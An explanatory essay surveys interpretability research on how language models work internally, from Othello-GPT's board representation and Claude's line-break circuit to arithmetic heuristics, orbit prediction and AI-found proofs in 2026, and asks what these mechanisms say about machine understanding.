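Later work suggests that near the end of a game, Othello-GPT relies less on its internal representation of the board and more on shortcuts. Beckmann and Queloz cite Lin and colleagues, who found rules that apply only when a particular square is played, and "clock neurons" that make the network more likely to predict edge squares late in the game.

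In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models use the board when they learn something new. They gave every possible board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned models on a small number of labelled games. A model that relies on the board should give the same label to two games that lead to the same position. The researchers scored models on this consistency and on their ability to tell different boards apart, with 1 being perfect and 0 uninformative.

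| Transformer | Treats identical boards alike | Tells different boards apart |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Othello first | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| Random starting weights | 0.708 | 0.843 |

Learning to play had not helped. The trained models tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves, which a model does not need to tell apart to predict a legal move.

These results are compatible with the earlier ones. The interventions show that Othello-GPT uses a representation of the board to choose moves, while the fine-tuning results show that a model may not use such a representation for other tasks. A person who knew the position could normally say which player had more discs, so the network's knowledge of the board is narrower than the word "knowledge" suggests.

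### How Claude decides where to break a line

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, first published by Anthropic in 2025, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a working language model. In text with a fixed line width, the model has to predict when a new line starts, but it receives the text as tokens, without being given the number of characters in each. In one example, lines hold about 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum". With a space and a full stop, the word takes up ten characters, so it does not fit, whereas "tin" would.

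The model first estimates how many characters the current line contains and how wide earlier lines were. Early attention heads roughly multiply the number of tokens by an average token length of about four characters, then correct for unusually long or short tokens. The average activations for character counts from 1 to 150 lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95 per cent of their variation.

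A curve makes the next step, comparing the count with the width, easier. Suppose the model stored a count i and a line width n as angles αi and αn on a plain circle. Rotating one of them by αr and taking the dot product gives

cos(α(n − i − r))

which peaks when exactly r characters remain. If both were positions on a straight line through the origin, the same operation would only multiply them, and the product would have no peak at the end of the line. The real curve has more twists than a circle, but Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that rotate it in this way. One head alone cannot distinguish five remaining characters from 17, so several heads with different offsets work together.

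The model then compares the remaining space with the length of the word it predicts next. It stores these two lengths in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the account by removing the six-dimensional space from an early layer. The loss rose substantially only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the activations for one count with those for another also changed whether the model started a new line.

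They also predicted a mistake the model would make. Some of the counting heads respond to "@@", which marks the start of a passage in certain computer files. Inserting it into the aluminium sentence, without changing the length of the line, diverted the heads' attention and disrupted the model's prediction of a line break. Most of the 180 character pairs tried had a moderate effect, and nearly all the disruptive ones looked like code or separators.

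Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, cites this study to argue against the idea that predicting tokens means looking up which token usually comes next. The example is relevant because a line break is itself a token. But the study covers one narrow skill and doesn't explain parts of it, such as how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines or handles uncertainty about the next word.

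### Whether networks run gradient descent on the prompt

In-context learning might work by a form of optimisation inside the network. Von Oswald and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that a simplified attention layer can perform one step of gradient descent on examples in its input. Suppose the prompt contains pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) and the task is to fit y = ux. Starting from u = 0, one step on the squared error gives u = η Σ yᵢxᵢ, so the prediction for a new input x is

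η Σ yᵢ(xᵢx)

An attention head compares the current input with earlier ones and adds up the information stored with them, weighted by how well they match. If the match is xᵢx and the stored information is yᵢ, the result is the same sum. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and η = 0.2, a new input of 3 gives 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6, which is correct for y = 2x, without any change to the network's weights. Von Oswald and colleagues also trained small transformers on such problems and found that they behaved much like this construction.

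This is weak evidence about language models, whose attention works differently and whose training consists mostly of ordinary text. *Do Pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen et al., 2023) compared in-context learning with actual gradient descent in the language model LLaMA-7B and found that the two behaved differently. One difference is that rearranging the examples in a prompt can change a language model's answers, whereas the sum above is the same in any order.

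Language models also have simpler ways to use a prompt. Beckmann and Queloz describe the induction head, a circuit of two attention heads that continues repeated patterns. When "Michael Jordan" appears in a text, the first head marks "Jordan" as the token that followed "Michael". If "Michael" appears again, the second head uses that mark to make "Jordan" more likely to come next. The circuit also works for random sequences of tokens, so it is a general procedure, but it does not minimise any error.

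### Arithmetic by a bag of heuristics

The modular adder was trained on one small task, with a penalty that favoured simple solutions. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied ordinary arithmetic in four language models that had learned it from general text. The models had to complete prompts like "226 − 68 =" in a single step, without writing out any working.

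In Llama3-8B, Nikankin and colleagues found a circuit that accounted for 96 per cent of the model's performance on arithmetic problems it got right, measured by the score it gave the correct answer. In each of the later layers, the circuit needed only about 200 neurons, or 1.5 per cent of that layer's neurons. Many of these neurons responded to a recognisable pattern. One was most active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of numbers in that range. An automatic test matched 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such pattern.

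Several rules together can give an answer that no single rule gives. If one neuron boosts results from 150 to 180, another boosts results ending in 8, and a third boosts results from 155 to 165, only 158 is boosted by all three. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models neither memorise all the answers nor follow a robust algorithm. Rules of this kind appeared early in training and already explained most of the models' performance.

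Whether this counts as calculation depends partly on how well the rules work together. Beckmann and Queloz describe how Claude adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimates that the sum is around 92, others compute that it ends in 5, and together these results give 95. This is a sensible method, and it works for pairs of numbers that never appeared in training. But a collection of rules can leave some cases uncovered, so a correct answer to one problem does not show that the rules cover the next.

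These findings also concern only answers given in one step. A model that writes out a column addition digit by digit can follow a proper algorithm even if each step relies on heuristics.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the paths of planets. They simulated ten million solar systems using Newton's laws and turned the positions into 20 billion tokens. On new solar systems, the model's predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position.

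They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Under Newton's law this force is proportional to

m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, and r is the distance between them. A model that already worked with these quantities should have needed few examples, but its predictions were poor. The researchers had a program search for a formula that matched the predicted forces in five separate samples of solar systems. It found five different formulas, all of them nonsensical. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include the distance at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

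Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the model received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token, so neighbouring positions started out as unrelated symbols. The trained model had only partly learned which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues built a version that received continuous coordinates and added noise to the earlier positions during training so that the model would learn to recover from small errors.

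What this version learned depended on how many earlier positions it could use. Two are enough in principle, because over a short interval Δt Newton's law gives approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GMΔt² r(t)/‖r(t)‖³

where r is now the planet's position relative to the sun, G the gravitational constant and M the sun's mass. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. A longer record also allows a different method, which is to fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue along it, as Kepler's first law suggests.

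Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look for both methods and measured the share of variation that each probe explained.

| Positions available | Gravitational force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% |

The model with 100 positions made more accurate predictions over long periods, because fitting an ellipse is less sensitive to noise. A researcher who chose the model with the lowest error would therefore have picked Kepler's method over Newton's.

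Liu and colleagues call the model that tracks an ellipse a curve-fitter and the model that represents force a physicist. That contrast is too sharp, because a model that tracks an ellipse has also learned something real about orbits. But Newton's law applies to many problems where an ellipse would not help. Liu and colleagues read the activations without changing them, so they have not shown that the network uses the force it represents. They also did not repeat the fine-tuning test that the earlier model had failed.

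### The same picture from different networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) compares small networks that each draw a single image, taking the coordinates of a point as input and giving its colour as output. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people repeatedly chose pictures they liked and a program made small changes to the networks that drew them. The others learned to reproduce the same pictures through SGD. The two groups produced matching images, but their internal organisation was very different.

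Two networks could draw the same symmetrical face with zero loss but compute it differently. One could calculate the distance from the centre line and use it to draw both eyes with the same few weights, while the other could draw each eye separately. Changing one weight in the first network would move both eyes, but in the second it might move only one. In the paper's terms, the second network has a fractured representation, because it stores one piece of information in several unconnected places. If the weight that moves the eye also distorts the mouth, the representation is entangled as well.

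The SGD-trained networks had fractured and entangled representations, while those of the evolved networks were much more orderly. The paper proposes that conventional training generally tends to produce such disorder, an idea close to Freeborn's fractured understanding hypothesis. The evidence for large models is still thin. The evolved networks also developed through a long series of earlier pictures, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of SGD. Gradient descent can also produce a very orderly network, as it did with Nanda and colleagues' adder. The image networks show that the output and the loss alone are not enough to tell how a network produces its results.

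### Grades of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz use evidence of this kind to replace the question of whether language models understand with three more specific questions. They take understanding to be a grasp of connections, and they distinguish three grades of understanding by what a network connects.

| Grade | What the network connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different descriptions of one thing | The Golden Gate Bridge direction |
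| State of the world | Things and facts about them, which may change | Othello-GPT's board |
| Principled | Many facts, through one compact rule | The circuit for modular addition |

For each grade, they want evidence that the internal structure affects the output, as well as evidence that a probe can read it.

A sceptic could object that a pocket calculator also has a compact circuit for every sum in its range, but few people would say it understands addition. Beckmann and Queloz could answer that the network found its rule by compressing examples, whereas engineers built the calculator's rule into it. But then two devices with identical circuits would differ in understanding only because of their histories. Someone who thinks understanding a rule requires being able to explain it, or to recognise when it applies, would say the small adder understands very little, whether or not history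 matters.

Beckmann and Queloz also argue that a language model is a "motley mix" of mechanisms, with general circuits, shortcuts and memorised text working in parallel, and that the better mechanism does not always determine the output. In studies of syllogisms they cite, a model has a circuit that follows the logical form, but other mechanisms override it when the statements sound implausible. On this view, a correct answer from a model gives less reason to trust its next one than a correct answer from a person who had grasped a principle.

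Some evidence that trained networks mix memorisation and reasoning comes from the loss landscape. Merullo and colleagues measured how sharply the loss curves when particular weights change, averaged over many inputs. Suppose one weight matters for only one input in a thousand and has a curvature of 100 for that input, while another matters for every input and has a curvature of 1. Their average curvatures are 0.1 and 1, so the specialised weight looks flatter. When they removed the flattest components, the models became much worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but largely kept their ability to reason logically and answer questions about a supplied text. The landscape therefore carries some information about mechanisms, though the researchers had to test the models' behaviour to find out what the flat components did.

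All three grades can describe knowledge fixed during training. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish such knowledge from fluid understanding, the ability to discover a new principle while solving a problem. They cite ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which a few examples illustrate an unfamiliar rule, as a test that was difficult for language models. On the second version, OpenAI's o3 scored 3 per cent in May 2025, according to Chollet and colleagues in *ARC-AGI-2*. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8 per cent, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The scores show that a model can now find such rules, but not how it does so.

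### New mathematics from trained networks

Two mathematical results from 2026 raise the same issue on a larger scale. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points allow at most five such pairs, and Erdős conjectured that for large sets the maximum grows only slightly faster than the number of points. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*.

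In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a version that the proof checker Lean can verify. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than the standard approximate methods. Scott Aaronson, in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

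A model cannot look up a proof that nobody has written, and it could not find one by chance. If a proof took 1,000 tokens and only two tokens were plausible at each step, there would be about 10³⁰¹ possible texts, so something in the system must steer the search very strongly towards useful steps. A critic can still call this interpolation between known techniques, but these results show that interpolation in that sense includes solving problems that had defeated specialists for decades. The label therefore no longer gives a reason to expect networks to fail at original mathematics.

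The results are much weaker evidence of how the model finds a proof, because Lean checks only whether each line of the finished proof follows. The network might represent the mathematical objects and work out their properties, or it might combine thousands of heuristics about which step looks promising. It could also do both, as mathematicians do. Much of the work may take place in the written chain of thought, where the model can test an idea and abandon it, rather than in any single pass through the network.

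In the same month, OpenAI published solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had tried about 4,000, so it made publishable progress on roughly 9 per cent. That is a remarkable rate for open problems, but the published successes alone would make the method look more reliable than it is.

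Finding the mechanism would take experiments like those on Othello-GPT. Researchers could look for the model's internal representation of an object in a proof, edit it to change one of the object's properties, and see whether the model's next steps fit the changed object. If the steps did fit, the model would be using a representation of the mathematics and not only of how proofs are usually written.
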